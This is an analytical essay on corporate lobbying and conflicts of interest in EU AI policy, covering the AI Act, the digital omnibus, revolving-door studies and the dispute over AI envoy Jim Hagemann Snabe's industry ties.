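TI EU appears not to have published a dedicated study of the AI Act, and its evidence on the law is little more than the mentions of AI in its 2021 and 2025 counts. Corporate Europe Observatory did publish a study, which found that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, in a year when Parliament and the national governments were negotiating the Act. TI EU found a similar share, 84%, for digital policy under Juncker, so AI seems to have been fairly typical.

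The records also leave out some of the most important lobbying. Lower-ranking Commission officials did not have to publish their meetings in 2023, and national governments still mostly don't. Late that year, France, Germany and Italy pressed for much lighter rules on general-purpose models. They won some concessions, but the final Act still put binding duties on the developers of these models.

The Act left the details of those duties to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2024 and 2025 with input from companies, academics and civil society. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the law. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in 2025 that the developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, while other participants had far fewer chances to speak.

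There is a reasonable case for giving developers some extra access, since they know how their models are tested and a voluntary code is of little use if nobody signs it. But neither is a reason for the experts not to hold separate sessions with critics as well. Most of the leading developers signed the final code in July 2025, but Meta refused, so the extra access did not produce a text that every company would accept.

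Technical standards raise a similar problem for the high-risk rules. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement, so whoever writes the standard decides much of what the law requires in practice. Private standards bodies write these standards, and Integrity Watch EU does not cover their meetings. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the process more transparent.

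### The digital omnibus

In November 2025, before most of the AI Act's high-risk rules had begun to apply, the Commission proposed loosening them in its digital omnibus, which would also amend data protection law. To prepare the omnibus, the Commission held five workshops, which it calls "reality checks". LobbyControl counted 138 participants, including 114 companies and nine civil society groups. Companies made up 83% of participants, almost the same as the business share in TI EU's 2018 study. The Commission also invited written comments from the public.

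The AI changes are now law. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028 instead of August 2027. The same law bans AI practices that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

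The data protection changes have progressed less smoothly. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026), an investigation with Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, describes how governments led by Cyprus, which then held the Council presidency, began removing some of the Commission's proposals early in the year. In March, a Meta lobbyist wrote to a Danish official that he had heard about this and asked to talk. In October, under the Irish presidency and with German support, the Council agreed a position that restored many of the proposals. Parliament still has to agree before they can become law.

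Duffy attributes the turnaround to a massive lobbying campaign. The email is good evidence that Meta followed the Council's closed negotiations and tried to influence them, which no EU meeting record would have revealed. It is weaker evidence that Meta succeeded, because the German government might have backed looser rules anyway. Its digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had said in September 2025, two months before the Commission made its proposal, that he wanted to give AI "the training data it needs". But he said this while presenting an award to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, so the industry may have partly shaped his view.

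TI EU's work on omnibuses mainly concerns sustainability law, not this package. But its objections to closed consultations with hand-picked participants also apply to the digital workshops.

### From access to influence

Kergueno accepts that access does not equal legislative impact. Officials may meet a company to question it or because it will have to carry out the law, and they may already agree with it. Meeting counts don't distinguish between these cases, and they leave out pressure through other channels. Meta's Joel Kaplan said in February 2025 that the company would turn to President Trump when it felt that EU rules discriminated against it. In March 2026, according to LobbyControl, von der Leyen postponed a €1 billion fine against Google, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. If so, the threat of tariffs may have helped Google more than its hundreds of meetings did.

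A better test compares what lobbyists asked for with the resulting law. Kergueno and colleagues tried this in October 2026 for Omnibus I, which weakened two directives on how large companies report and manage their effects on people and the environment. They started with the closed roundtable of February 2025. At least two-thirds of the 110 organisations on its list were business interests, and 13 called themselves NGOs. Leaving aside EU-wide associations, the participants came from only 12 member states, and more of them had links to the United States than to most individual EU countries. The group made up about 0.5% of the Register but had more than a tenth of all Commission lobby meetings since December 2024.

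TI EU complained that it took 17 months to get the participant list, but Artibani (2026), a co-author of the study, did not file the request until February 2026, a year after the roundtable. The Commission sent an agenda without the names. In his appeal, Artibani pointed out that the media had published the original agenda, with the participating organisations, around the time of the event. The Commission's deletion of names that were already public is hard to defend, but a determined reader could have found many of the participants much earlier.

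The study found that companies accounted for 82% of the meetings held by Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner in charge of the law, and 73% of those held by Jörgen Warborn, Parliament's rapporteur, as Kotecký (2026) reported in *Pod vlivem korporací*. Reducing paperwork for small and medium-sized businesses was a main justification for the omnibus, but these businesses accounted for less than 4% of the two politicians' combined meetings. The final directive of February 2026 covered fewer companies and dropped the duty to adopt a climate transition plan. Kergueno and colleagues say this outcome closely reflects the demands of a narrow set of industry voices. ExxonMobil, which met Dombrovskis the day before the roundtable, later claimed that one of the directives had been "modified because of our advocacy".

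This is much stronger evidence than a count of meetings, because it connects particular companies to particular changes. But it does not establish that the lobbying caused those changes. Von der Leyen had announced the omnibus in November 2024, before the roundtable and before Dombrovskis took up his new post. Many governments and MEPs wanted to cut regulation for their own political reasons. ExxonMobil's boast is useful, but lobbyists have an incentive to exaggerate their success to their employers. The company had also asked President Trump to raise the issue in trade talks, so even if it did change the law, its meetings in Brussels may not have been the reason.

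A fuller test would list all the main demands from industry and its opponents before the vote, then record which side won each one. It would pay special attention to points on which the Commission or Parliament changed its mind after hearing from lobbyists. A comparison published by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl in January 2026 found that the Commission's proposal for the digital omnibus closely matched Big Tech's demands. It could not cover what companies later won or lost in Parliament and the Council.

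The Commission disputes TI EU's findings, according to *Transparency kritisiert Einfluss von US-Lobbyisten auf EU-Politiker* (Verstl, 2026). It has described the roundtable as part of an "intense outreach to stakeholders" and said the fast procedure was needed to support growth and keep European companies competitive. The Ombudswoman had already rejected part of this defence in November 2025, when she found maladministration in the handling of Omnibus I, according to *EU commission mishandled urgent sustainability simplification rules, Ombudswoman says* (MLex, 2025). The Commission had failed to justify the urgency and had given its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the proposal. Her finding supports TI EU's complaint about procedure but does not address whether companies got the changes they wanted.

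Businesses deny that the EU has given them what they want. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, many of which called the simplification drive slow, costly and complicated. Martynas Barysas of the employers' group BusinessEurope said the drive was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks. Meta told the Irish government that the digital omnibus "falls significantly short" and asked for a pause on new digital laws. These complaints show that companies have not won everything, but they are poor evidence of how much influence companies have, because lobbyists who win one concession still have reason to ask for another.

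### Disclosure or restriction

TI EU proposes making lobbying more transparent and more balanced. In 2021, alongside its usual demands on registration and publication, it asked policymakers to seek out a better mix of interests. In 2022, Kergueno asked for "roughly equal numbers of commercial and non-commercial interests".

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also want stricter disclosure, with a legally binding register, but they don't think that is enough. They call for "lobby firewalls" to protect digital rights from Big Tech, modelled on the EU's commitment to shield health policy from the tobacco industry. Under international tobacco guidelines, officials should meet the industry only when strictly necessary to regulate it, and should do so openly. LobbyControl admits that the EU applies its tobacco commitment very imperfectly.

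The best argument for a firewall is that disclosing meetings has not led to balanced access. The Commission publishes far more meetings than it did in 2014, but LobbyControl, citing the news outlet Table.media, reports that NGOs' share of meetings with commissioners' cabinets fell from 22% in von der Leyen's first term to 16% in her second. Both figures cover the same rank of official, so the new publication rules cannot explain the drop.

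The tobacco analogy is weaker because health ministries want people to stop smoking, whereas the EU wants people to use AI and needs to know how the models work to regulate them. Even with a firewall around them, the five companies could also still lobby through their trade associations, consultancies and allies in Washington. Officials would have to decide whether to exclude a group such as Bruegel because Google is a member.

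The two remedies are more similar in practice than they sound. If business has 82% of digital meetings, officials who wanted to reach TI EU's equal split without adding meetings would have to cut those with business by almost four-fifths. Otherwise, non-commercial groups would have to attend more than four times as many meetings as they do now, and few have the staff for that. TI EU's target would therefore restrict companies' access too, though it would treat Google the same as a small software firm.

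## Conflicts of interest, job moves, ethics oversight and whistleblowers

A company may not need a lobby meeting to influence a policymaker who used to work for it, still does or hopes to in the future. TI EU has campaigned for years for stricter rules on all three situations.

A conflict of interest exists when someone's private interests could affect how they carry out a public duty, even if they have done nothing wrong. Bribery requires someone to give or promise an official a benefit in return for a favour. The revolving door, the movement of people between public office and organisations that lobby it, is usually legal. But an official who hopes for a job with a company may treat it leniently, and a former official can use old contacts to lobby.

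Disclosure works better against conflicts of interest than against bribery. After the Qatargate scandal of 2022, MEPs had to publish more of their meetings, but an MEP taking a bribe is unlikely to publish the meeting where it was arranged. Outside jobs are easier to spot if MEPs have to declare them. Integrity Watch EU's list of side jobs can show that an MEP earns money from a company with a stake in a law, but it can't show that the money changed a vote.

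### From EU office to lobbying

*Access all areas* (Kergueno, 2017), TI EU's main study of the revolving door, traced the careers of 485 former MEPs and 27 former commissioners from the term that ended in 2014. Among those who had left politics, more than 50% of the commissioners and 30% of the MEPs were working for organisations on the Transparency Register (Freund, 2017, *Transparency International EU report shows extent of hiring of former EU politicians*).

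These percentages overstate how many became lobbyists. They leave out people who stayed in politics, so the 30% does not apply to all 485 MEPs. The Register also includes charities, trade unions and think tanks, and someone who works for a registered organisation may never lobby. Of the 485 MEPs who left in 2014, 26 (about 5%) were working for lobbying consultancies in Brussels, which is a narrower but more informative measure.

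Kergueno was most worried about senior decision-makers who go straight into jobs where they try to influence former colleagues, or who join organisations they used to regulate. The headline percentages don't measure how common such moves are, because they take into account neither how each person's old responsibilities relate to the new job nor how soon the person moved.

Technology companies have hired from the EU institutions too. In 2017, half of Google's registered lobbyists had previously worked for the EU, according to Freund. TI EU's 2021 study of the industry found that three of Facebook's five lobbyists with passes to Parliament had come straight from EU institutions. That is a small sample, and it excludes any former officials who lobbied for Facebook without a pass.

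By the same broad measure, TI EU is part of the revolving door. Its director came from Parliament, and Freund later became an MEP. One of its board members used to be secretary-general of the Ombudsman's office, which is now investigating a complaint that TI EU helped to bring. None of this is evidence of improper influence, but it shows why anyone who counts job moves also needs to look at what people do in their new jobs.

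Freund accepted that organisations benefit from former politicians' experience, but he objected to people drawing up laws one minute and lobbying former colleagues on the same issues the next. TI EU's remedy was a cooling-off period, during which a former politician may not take certain jobs or lobby. When the study came out, commissioners had an 18-month period and MEPs had none. A longer period makes a politician's contacts less valuable to an employer, but makes it harder for people who lose an election to find work in the field they know best.

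### The AI envoy

The most prominent current dispute is about Jim Hagemann Snabe, who holds public and private posts at the same time. On 3 June 2026 the Commission named Snabe, the Danish chairman of the German industrial company Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI. He advises von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, and will write a report with recommendations. The post is unpaid and runs until 31 March 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*.

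A week later TI EU, Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and The Good Lobby asked the Commission to revoke the appointment. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), objects to Snabe's ties to five companies:

| Company | Snabe's tie | Possible conflict | What the Commission announced on 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | Chairman of the supervisory board | Has large stakes in AI and lobbied to narrow the AI Act | No change |
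| Google Cloud | Advisory board member | Sells cloud and AI services | Seat suspended |
| C3.ai | Board member, with shares worth over $4 million | Sells AI software to businesses | Seat suspended, nothing on the shares |
| Bloom Energy | Board member and shareholder | Supplies on-site power for data centres | Nothing |
| Temasek | Board member | Invests in Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent and Alibaba | Nothing |

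Snabe's shares are a more direct problem than his link to Temasek. Temasek is an investment fund with holdings across the digital industry, so his advice would have to affect a large part of the sector to make much difference to it. But if he recommends building more data centres and the EU does so, Bloom Energy could sell more power equipment and his stake could gain value. Suspending his seat at C3.ai frees him from his work for the company for a few months, but he still gains if its share price rises.

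Siemens is the hardest case, because Snabe still chairs its board and the company has lobbied on rules that affect his brief. It declares a lobbying budget of at least €3.5 million a year. The digital omnibus deal of 7 May 2026 moved much of the AI used in factories and machinery from the AI Act to separate machinery rules. The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash* (2026) reports that Siemens was among the companies that had lobbied hardest to weaken the Act, and that Germany led the push for this exemption.

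Snabe became envoy only after that deal, so he cannot have used the post to obtain it. But his mandate includes advising on how innovation fits with EU legislation, which could involve the same rules. An envoy only advises, so Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, went too far in telling The Next Web that the industry would now "get to decide" how Europe integrates AI. The European Commission (2026) says special advisers work around 25 days a year on average, which would be about 20 days over a term as long as Snabe's.

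The Commission's main argument is that it needs Snabe's expertise because it does not have the same breadth of knowledge in-house. He has more than 25 years of experience in the IT industry and used to be co-chief executive of the software company SAP. The argument is plausible, but the Commission could also have got his advice by meeting him as chairman of Siemens and disclosing the meeting, whereas his role as envoy puts the Commission's authority behind his advice.

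The Commission also said it had checked for conflicts beforehand and found none. Cuomo (2026) reported that he can keep the Siemens chairmanship but will attend fewer board meetings. The Commission promised safeguards for when he leaves the post and may return to industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026).

The Commission's rules on special advisers require the responsible commissioner to ensure that an adviser's duties do not conflict with their outside activities. Article 11a of the EU Staff Regulations, which also covers special advisers, bars them from dealing with a matter in which they have a personal interest "such as to impair" their independence. An adviser with one narrow interest could comply by staying out of that subject, but Snabe's brief covers data centres, chips, cloud services, large language models and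 the use of AI across industry, so avoiding every subject that affects Siemens or his shares would leave him little to advise on.

The complainants therefore have a strong case, but Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory overstates it when he says that the appointment "undoubtedly violates" the rules (quoted by Engelbrecht-Bogdanov). Article 11a leaves room for judgement about when an interest impairs someone's independence, and outsiders have not seen how the Commission made that judgement.

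In June, 41 centre-left MEPs also raised concerns about a possible conflict of interest involving Snabe (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*). The Commission told lawmakers in August that it could not release documents from its assessment for privacy reasons (Borak, 2026, *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser*). Privacy is a fair reason to withhold details of someone's family or private finances, but not to withhold all of the reasoning about board seats that are already public. The Commission could publish a summary that lists each interest and explains why it is acceptable or what Snabe must do about it.

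The four groups had still received no reply to their letter by 10 September, when the Ombudsman opened an inquiry. At first she asked the Commission only to reply, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). By 12 November the case had grown into a more serious inquiry into whether the Commission had followed the Staff Regulations and its own rules on special advisers, as the title of the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) indicates. Transparency International EU responded by again calling on the Commission to rescind the appointment.

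### Who enforces the rules

The Snabe case shows why TI EU wants independent enforcement. The Commission chose him, assessed his conflicts of interest and decided what to disclose about the assessment. The Ombudsman can investigate and criticise the Commission but cannot cancel the appointment.

In 2017 TI EU called for an ethics body, similar to those in France and Canada, to oversee ethics and revolving-door cases across the EU institutions, with the power to impose sanctions. In 2024 the institutions agreed to set up a joint body on ethical standards for their members, such as commissioners and MEPs. Snabe is a special adviser, not a member of the Commission, so that description doesn't cover him. TI EU's proposal was broad enough to include his case.

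Enforcement is also patchy at EU agencies. The Ombudsman reviewed how they handle the revolving door and found that seven had rules on conflicts of interest arising from board members' activities after they leave. Only four checked whether former staff obeyed restrictions on their later work, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* (2026). Without such checks, cooling-off periods do little. The Ombudsman has since published good practice guidelines for the agencies.

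Outsiders can do some of this checking if they have records. The four groups learned of Snabe's shares in C3.ai and Bloom Energy from filings with the US financial regulator, not from anything the Commission had published. Without such records, the public often depends on insiders. TI EU campaigned for the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which protects people who report breaches of EU law. The AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. That extension could cover, for example, an employee who reports that their company is running a banned social scoring system.
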